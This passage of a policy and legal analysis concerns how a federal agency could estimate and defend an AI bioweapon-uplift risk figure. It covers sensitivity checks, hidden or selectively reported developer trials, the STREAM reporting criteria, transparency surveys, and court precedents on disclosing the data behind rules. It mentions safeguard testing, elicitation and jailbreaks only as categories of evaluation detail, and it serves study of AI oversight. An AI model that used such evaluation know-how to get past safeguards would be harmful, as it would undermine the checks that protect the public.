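| Range for uplift | −0.03 to 0.33 | Just below 0 to 0.0066 | Yes, from the four counts |
| Range for safeguard failure | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.00075 to 0.0075 | Yes |
| Public evidence only | Uplift 0.05, safeguard failure 0.5 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Dropping one developer | Average uplift 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.002 to 0.004 | Only if the agency publishes each result |
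| Stricter scoring | 8 successes against 5 | 0.0015 | No |
| Selective reporting | Reported trial was the lowest of three | 0.0046 | Yes, but the number of trials is a guess |

The sceptics' objection is right about scoring and cheating. Checking these requires the volunteers' answers or records of what they did, so the public has to trust the agency or an approved outsider who repeats the work in confidence. Most of the other checks require little trust once the agency has published its formula and a few figures.

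### Errors that no check can catch

Suppose the developer also ran a trial that it never disclosed to the agency, in which the model worked as an agent, with software that let it search databases and plan experiments by itself. Of the volunteers who used it, 60% succeeded, an uplift of 45 points, which would put the estimate at 0.009. The agency's bound for selective reporting was 0.0046, because the agency assumed that any hidden trials were like the one it had seen. The agency could not have discovered the agent trial by recalculating the results of the reported one.

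The agency can make this less likely by asking the developer for a signed list of every uplift trial it has run on the model. It can also ask for preregistration, in which the developer files its trial plans with an outside party before starting. Somebody will then notice if the result of a planned trial never appears. A developer could still run a trial without registering it.

All the checks also reuse the same task. If planning an experiment on paper has little to do with carrying one out, the estimate is wrong under every scoring rule. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies, and many strongly doubted that paper exercises could stand in for real threats. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but for safety they often use a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent, and the substitute may be easier or harder to make than the agent itself.

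Rescoring also cannot correct for weak elicitation or for volunteers who did not know how to use the model well, and it cannot reveal a route to harm that the agency left out of its formula. For example, a model that helped attackers buy restricted materials might not raise this trial's success rate.

### What the STREAM standard would have the agency publish

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM's 28 reporting criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society groups. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all. They wrote the criteria for developers, but an agency could use them as a list of what to request from a developer and then publish. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model, and gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies. The table combines the two and applies them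 to the invented trial.

| Subject | What the agency could publish | What could stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Type of attacker, type of weapon, why the task is a reasonable stand-in | Name of the pathogen |
| Task | Length and format, how the developer designed it, a redacted sample with an answer | Full instructions |
| Scoring | Number and qualifications of the graders, whether they knew which group they were grading, how often they agreed | The answers and the detailed marking notes |
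| Model | Exact version, which safeguards were on, how it differs from the version on sale | Model weights and training methods |
| Elicitation | Tools, time limits, training for volunteers, hours spent improving prompts | Prompts, code and ways around safeguards |
| Volunteers | Recruitment, education, pay, access to the internet, steps to prevent cheating | Names |
| Results | Counts, intervals, results under other conditions | Transcripts |
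| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion, whether the developer decided this beforehand, any serious disagreement | Hazardous details behind a disagreement |

Very little in the middle column would help a terrorist or a competitor. The sample task is the most sensitive item, and STREAM shows how to redact one, using an invented question about modifying a pathogen. It blacks out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps but leaves the question's structure and the approximate length of each deleted passage, so readers can see how hard the question is without learning the answer.

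An agency could partly address concerns about elicitation by publishing results under several test conditions. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software. With more time as well, and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%. Without seeing any prompts, a reader learns that elicitation can add at least 16 points. If the score was still rising steeply when the testers stopped, more elicitation would probably have raised it further.

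It would also help the agency to know in advance what result would count as alarming. In STREAM's example of preregistration, a developer lists five conditions and agrees to raise the model's risk level if three of them hold. One condition is an uplift of at least 30 points for novices. The invented trial found an uplift of 15 points, below that threshold, but its interval extends to 33. A developer that set the threshold without saying how it would treat uncertainty could still choose the more convenient interpretation afterwards.

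STREAM does not penalise a developer for omitting a detail that is too sensitive to publish if the developer gives it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party. The public then knows that somebody has looked at the missing prompts or jailbreaks, but how much more they learn depends on the statement. "We reviewed the elicitation and consider it close to the best available" would help an agency far more than "we received the elicitation details."

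Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a further document, a claim inventory, in which authors list every safety claim with its scope, the materials needed to check it and the uncertainties that restricted access creates. For the invented estimate, the inventory would have four main entries and would show that the public can check two of the inputs and that two depend on the developer.

An agency that published everything in the table would meet a reporting standard, but that would not make the underlying test a good one. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed, as long as reviewers have the information to see the flaws. The agency would still have to argue that planning on paper predicts success in a laboratory.

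### How much developers publish now

Reed and colleagues, all of whom helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully. But no report came close to meeting 16 on any single test. Gemini's best result was 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Opus 4's was 11 of 23.

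The developers often left out different information. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google's results, Gemini beat the experts on three of its six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Google's original chart compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level.

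All three reports missed the same seven criteria. No developer gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation or said concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. These omissions matter more to a federal estimate than a missing interval, which an agency can often calculate for itself. The comparison is more than a year old, covers reports published before STREAM, and leaves out uplift studies. It shows what the better reports lacked in 2025, and some developers may have improved since.

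A wider survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), found even less disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers describe this as a decline, but the drop overstates how much disclosure fell, because they made several indicators stricter, added new companies and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. A few companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed.

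The findings on evaluations are more useful here than the average:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the safeguard tests | 0 |

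IBM, which scored 95 overall, was the company with reproducible risk tests. Its flagship was an open-weight model that cost about $10 million to build, so its example shows that publishing a risk test is practical, but not that a frontier developer could safely publish its bioweapons tests. The zero for safeguards is more troubling, because the safeguard figure changed the invented estimate tenfold, and an agency could not have found a public, checkable number to replace it from any of the 13 companies.

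Wan and colleagues count a test as reproducible only if the code and prompts are open, which is stricter than OMB's standard. A developer could therefore score zero on these indicators and still provide evidence that an agency is allowed to use.

Evidence from 2026 is less complete. Vishwarupe and colleagues examine Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. They call this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, yet outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) explains that the Partnership on AI report covers what happens after release, including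 usage and incidents. Better public data on misuse would help an agency replace its guess of ten attempts a year with a better-supported estimate.

The agency would also need to say how much risk is too much, and developers' own policies offer little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

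These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some have also revised their frameworks since December 2025. But the weakest areas closely match the gaps in the invented estimate. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already thought of. Such searches are how an agency might learn of a route to harm missing from its formula. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

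An agency that published a figure of 0.003 catastrophic incidents a year could not compare it with a limit the developer had already set, so it would have to explain what the number means. If a catastrophic incident would kill a million people, 0.003 incidents a year amounts to an average of 3,000 deaths a year, nearly all of them in rare disasters. The agency can publish this reasoning in full because none of it depends on the developer's data.

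## How a challenge to such an estimate would proceed

Once an agency has published its figure and reasoning, people who think the figure is wrong can ask the agency to correct it. If the agency uses the figure in a rule, they can also sue over the rule. Supporters and sceptics of confidential evidence disagree about how vulnerable to challenge an agency would be if it relied on such evidence. An agency can defend secrecy fairly easily in the correction process, but judges have rejected several decisions because the agency hid the data it relied on.

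### Requests for correction

Under OMB's 2002 guidelines, "affected persons" can ask an agency to correct information it has disseminated, but OMB did not define the term. A developer whose model the estimate covers would surely qualify, and a hospital that expects to lose access to the model presumably would too. A researcher who only thinks the arithmetic is wrong has a weaker claim.

The agency then has 120 days to reply, unless the requester agrees to wait longer. OMB set this limit in 2019 because agencies had often extended their own deadlines and taken a year or more. The reply must address each argument about data quality and cite any peer review that directly considered the issue. It should also explain "as fully as practicable" what data the agency used, how it analysed them and why it chose those methods. The agency may not argue about policy, so if a developer says that the estimate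 overstates uplift, the agency can't answer that the model is dangerous enough to restrict anyway.

The agency must show OMB a draft of its reply before sending it, so that OMB can check whether the reply follows these instructions. This review could correct a careless reply but would not be independent of the administration.

A requester who disagrees with the reply can appeal within the agency. The officials who handle the appeal must not have worked on the first reply. OMB wants them to be senior enough to overrule the officials who did, and suggests a panel of senior managers. The agency should consult any other agency that has an interest in the outcome. If it had relied on a CAISI test, for example, it would probably need to consult CAISI. The 120-day limit applies to the first reply, and each agency sets its own limit for appeals.

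If the requester objected only to the secrecy, the request would probably fail, because the guidelines let agencies protect trade secrets and other compelling interests. The requester would do better to identify something the agency had to disclose despite the secrecy but left out, such as documentation of its robustness checks or whether the model's safeguards were on during the uplift trial. The requester could prove either omission from the published estimate alone.

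It would be much harder to show that the private data were wrong. If the study had passed independent peer review, the requester would need a "persuasive showing" to rebut the presumption of objectivity, and would have little evidence to offer without seeing the volunteers' answers.

In 2003, the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce used the procedure to request unpublished data from a trial funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The agency had cited the trial when it told the public that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. It refused the request and then the appeal. The groups sued, and a federal appeals court held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the Information Quality Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. A requester who loses an appeal to an agency therefore probably cannot take the same complaint to court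 under the Act.

Even a successful request may change little. An agency need only correct information to the degree it considers appropriate, given the information's nature and timeliness. It might add a sentence about the safeguards and leave the estimate unchanged. It can also reject claims "made in bad faith or without justification." OMB's procedure does not suspend a policy while the agency considers a request.

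The timetable is also slow for AI. Commerce lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, and an agency could take more than six times as long to send its first reply. In urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to homeland security, OMB allows agencies to waive the standards temporarily if their own guidelines provide for it.

### The duty to show the public the data behind a rule

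A lawsuit over a rule can do more, because a judge can cancel the rule. The challenger would rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. It requires an agency to give notice of a proposed rule and let people comment, and it lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions.

The Act does not expressly tell agencies to publish their data. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, developed that duty in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). EPA had based its emission limits for new cement plants partly on tests at existing plants, but manufacturers could not get the details of those tests in time to comment on them. The court sent the limits back to EPA, reasoning that an agency should not make a rule using data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

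*American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008) applied the duty to redacted documents. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had written rules for internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would interfere with their signals. The FCC published its staff's studies of this interference with some passages removed. The court held that the public should have been able to comment on the full text of the studies the FCC had relied on, and warned that such omissions might make it "impossible to reproduce an agency's results." That is close to OMB's standard, although the court was applying the Administrative Procedure Act. Because the removed passages were the work of the FCC's own staff, the court did not decide what an agency must do with a company's trade secrets.

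A more recent example is the D.C. Circuit's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023). The Commission had effectively banned cords on custom-made blinds because young children can strangle on them. It estimated the rule's benefits at about $23 million, based partly on its own database of 209 deaths and near-deaths. In 123 of those cases, it did not know whether the blind was custom-made or stock.

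The manufacturers' association had to file freedom-of-information requests to see the incident reports, and received only about a third of them, heavily redacted. The Commission produced a spreadsheet summarising the incidents only after the association sued. The D.C. Circuit held that the reports were critical factual material and that the Commission should have published them during the rulemaking. It doubted that the spreadsheet would have been enough even if published on time. The Commission said it was protecting victims' medical and personal information, but the court answered that the Commission could have redacted the sensitive parts. The court vacated the rule because of this failure to publish and because of errors in the cost-benefit analysis and the effective date.

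An AI agency could make the same mistake with an uplift study. It might publish the estimate of 0.003 incidents a year from the earlier example but leave out the number of volunteers who succeeded. If it gave those counts to a judge a year later, that would be too late for anyone to comment on them.

### Data the agency does not hold

The agency's best precedent is *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002), a case on air standards in which the court said that requiring agencies to obtain and publish the data behind every study would be impractical and unnecessary. EPA had relied on published research without having the underlying data. In the window covering case, the D.C. Circuit said that this reasoning does not help an agency that has the data and leaves them out of the record.

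So it matters how an agency gets its evidence from a developer.

| How the agency uses the developer's tests | Closest precedent | Likely position in court |
|---|---|---|
| It cites a published system card and never receives the transcripts | *American Trucking* | It probably need not obtain the transcripts, but must show that trusting the system card was reasonable |
| Its staff read the transcripts on the developer's computers and take no copies | None is very close | Uncertain |
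| It has copies of the transcripts and leaves them out of the record | *Window Covering* | Exposed, unless it publishes what it can and justifies withholding the rest |

An agency that cites only a system card has a weaker case than EPA did. The main air pollution studies had passed peer review and an independent reanalysis, while a system card is a company's own account of its product. Under *American Trucking*, the agency might not have to obtain the transcripts, but a judge could still find it arbitrary to base a major restriction on a few paragraphs from an interested party.

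Reading the transcripts at the developer's office might keep them outside the publication duty in Executive Order 14303, but it is less likely to keep them out of the court record, because judges are supposed to have the same information the agency had when it decided. If officials read 500 transcripts and changed the estimate because of them, a challenger could fairly argue that those transcripts belong in the record, wherever the files are stored.

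An estimate that rests mainly on a developer's private trial therefore seems closer to *Window Covering* than to *American Trucking*, at least once officials have examined the results themselves. The main difference is that the Commission had only a general concern about privacy, while an AI agency could cite the Trade Secrets Act.

### Confidential business information in court

That difference would help the agency only up to a point, as the D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2017) shows. A passengers' group had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set a minimum size for airline seats, arguing that cramped rows would slow an evacuation. The FAA refused, saying that airlines' seat spacing was safe because evacuation tests had succeeded with rows 28 and 29 inches apart. It left those tests out of the record because they were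 "proprietary."

The D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency may keep confidential business information out of the public record "in certain narrow situations," if it discloses as much as it can. In 1998 the court had let the Drug Enforcement Administration do so in a licensing hearing. But the FAA had not explained why it had to withhold the tests entirely, and it would not give them to the court under seal or in redacted form. The court wrote, "We cannot affirm the sufficiency of what we cannot see," and told the FAA to reconsider.

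Courts give an agency a great deal of latitude when it declines to make a rule, and they accept a thinner record than they would for a new rule. The FAA lost despite that latitude, and an agency that imposed a restriction based on secret tests would have less of it.

The FAA's lawyer also could not say whether the tests had included larger passengers, which was central to the group's complaint. An AI agency would be in a similar position if it cited a developer's finding of no dangerous uplift but could not say how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. The court added that it will not defer to an agency on a fact that is "capable of exact proof" when no evidence supports it. The number of volunteers who completed a task is such a fact, but the chance that a model's safeguards will fail next year depends more on judgement. A court would probably defer more to the agency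 on that estimate, as long as the agency explained its reasoning.

Sealing the transcripts would let the judge see them, but it wouldn't let anyone comment on them before the agency decides. An agency can reduce that problem with a protective order, which lets selected outsiders see confidential material if they promise not to share it. The FCC did this in the 2010s when it reconsidered how to regulate the prices of business data lines. Outside lawyers and consultants who accepted the order's terms could analyse telephone and cable companies' confidential data in a secure online system.

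A similar order for an uplift study could let a rival developer hire a statistician to recompute the result, while barring the rival's own engineers from seeing the prompts. Such an order would suit scored answers better than working jailbreaks. The public would still need a summary. After *Window Covering*, a list of headline results might not be enough, so the agency would be safer publishing redacted samples as well.

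### Proving that secrecy made a difference

Under the D.C. Circuit's test in *American Radio Relay*, a challenger must show that it had "something useful to say" about the missing data that might have let it mount a credible challenge. It does not have to show that its comments would have changed the agency's decision. The window-blind manufacturers passed this test because they had already raised several concerns about the Commission's figures and could have used the incident reports to develop those concerns further.

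For an AI estimate, a vague complaint about hidden data might fail the test. A company would do better to say that it had run similar trials, that graders often disagreed about which answers counted as successes, and that it would have checked the agency's grading for the same problem. If the agency had already published the results under stricter scoring, it could answer that it had dealt with this concern. A judge might still think outsiders should have had the chance to check the scoring.

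A successful challenge can take a long time. The court decided the window covering case about nine and a half months after the Commission published its rule, even though the judges had ordered an expedited schedule. The airline seat case took almost 18 months from the FAA's refusal. The window covering manufacturers also persuaded the court to put the rule on hold while it considered the case. If a court put an AI restriction on hold, the model could stay on sale until the judges ruled, and its developer might have replaced it by then.

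Some judges have also criticized the duty to publish data. In *American Radio Relay*, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that the duty had no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act requires an agency to announce the terms or subject of a proposed rule and doesn't mention studies. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, challengers would lose their argument from *Portland Cement*. They could probably still use the reasoning in the airline seat case, which depends on a court's need to see evidence for the agency's decision.

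### What H.R. 6329 would change

The *Information Quality Assurance Act*, H.R. 6329, would give firmer support to the duty to publish data. Representative Lisa McClain, its sponsor, told the House that agencies too often base rules on incomplete data or outdated science. William Timmons, who managed the debate for the Republicans, said the bill would keep many disputes about agencies' information out of court, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The House voted 362 to 1 for the bill, according to the U.S. Congress roll call. A similar bill had passed the House 377 to 4 in the previous Congress.

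OMB's guidance under the bill would tell agencies to put critical factual material in a rule's public docket and, if they take comments on the rule, to take comments on that material too. If the material later changed in a way that could affect the rule, the agency would have to add the new version before issuing the rule. The bill also applies the disclosure duty to guidance documents, so an agency that relied on a developer's trial to write published, voluntary advice on testing AI models would have to disclose the trial or explain why it could not.

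The exceptions are broad. The exception for material protected by statute would cover most trade secrets. Agencies must also apply the disclosure duty consistently with the Freedom of Information Act, the Privacy Act, copyright and patents, and as far as is feasible given the cost to the government. So an agency could probably keep most raw transcripts out of the docket.

The duty to explain each withholding would make a bare claim that tests are "proprietary" hard to defend. If an agency withheld both the prompts and the number of successful volunteers, and explained only that the prompts were trade secrets, a challenger could point out that it had given no reason for withholding the number. But an agency that carefully explained each omission would be in a stronger position than it is now, because it could show that it had followed a procedure Congress wrote.

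The bill does not define critical factual material, so agencies and judges would probably look to the existing cases. It also creates no new right to sue, and a challenger would presumably still use the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that the agency had ignored its own instructions. Because the disclosure duty covers only rules and guidance, it would not apply to a private letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June.

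The Senate has not passed H.R. 6329. A U.S. Congress tracker lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 25 February 2026. In *House Passes Oversight Committee Legislation to Improve Information Access*, the House Oversight Committee's chairman urged the Senate to pass it along with a bill on education requirements for federal contractors. The Senate committee approved the contractor bill in August, according to its chief clerk (Kilbride, 2026, *Business Meeting on August 6, 2026*). H.R. 6329 will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

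### Who might bring a challenge

Anyone who sues over a rule must usually show that it causes them a concrete injury. The association of window-blind manufacturers could easily show this because the rule regulated its members. The table compares the people most likely to dispute an estimate that rests on one developer's private trial.

| Challenger | Access to the data | Best argument | Main difficulty |
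|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that ran the trial | Full | The agency misread the trial or used it for something it did not measure | It cannot complain that its own data were hidden from it |
| A rival developer under the same rule | None, except perhaps under a protective order | It could have found errors because it runs similar tests | The agency cannot simply hand it a competitor's secrets |
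| A business that uses the model | None | The rule is costly and the agency hid the evidence for it | It may lack the expertise to say what it would have checked |
| A safety group that thinks the estimate is too low | None | The agency relied on reassuring tests that nobody can examine | It may struggle to show a concrete injury |
| An independent researcher | None | The published formula or assumptions are wrong | It probably has to use comments or a request for correction |

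The passengers' group that won the airline seat case later failed to get the FAA's documents on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the agency grounded after two crashes killed 346 people. The group used the Freedom of Information Act to seek the documents behind the FAA's decision to let the aircraft fly again, according to Justia's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023). The D.C. Circuit held that the agency could withhold them as confidential commercial information. The documents consisted almost entirely of Boeing's technical data and its methods of showing that it met the safety rules, according to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023).

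In its 2017 case, the group argued that the FAA could not justify a decision with tests that it kept even from the judges. In its 2023 case, it sought the documents themselves, which the law protected. A safety group seeking a developer's transcripts would probably lose a similar records case, but it could still challenge an agency decision that relied on them, such as a refusal to regulate AI because of a developer's reassuring tests.

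The developer that ran the tests has the most information and can choose how much of it to disclose. Suppose an agency proposes a restriction based on a trial that found an uplift of 15 points. The developer comments that a second, unpublished trial found none, and offers a one-page summary but no transcripts. The agency can't check the summary, and the developer may have other trials it hasn't mentioned.

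The agency should ask for the full results of the second trial and a list of all the others. If the developer refuses, the agency can explain in its final rule why it gave the summary little weight. A court would probably accept that explanation, since the developer had the evidence and chose not to provide it. The developer would also have trouble producing the transcripts for the first time in court, because judges normally consider only what the agency had when it decided.

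If the developer hands over the second trial, it will probably ask the agency to keep the trial confidential. The agency might then lower its estimate and drop the restriction because of evidence that only it and the developer have seen. A safety group that could show an injury would have much the same complaint about the second trial that the passengers' group had about the evacuation tests. The agency should settle what it may publish before it accepts the transcripts, while the developer still wants something from it.
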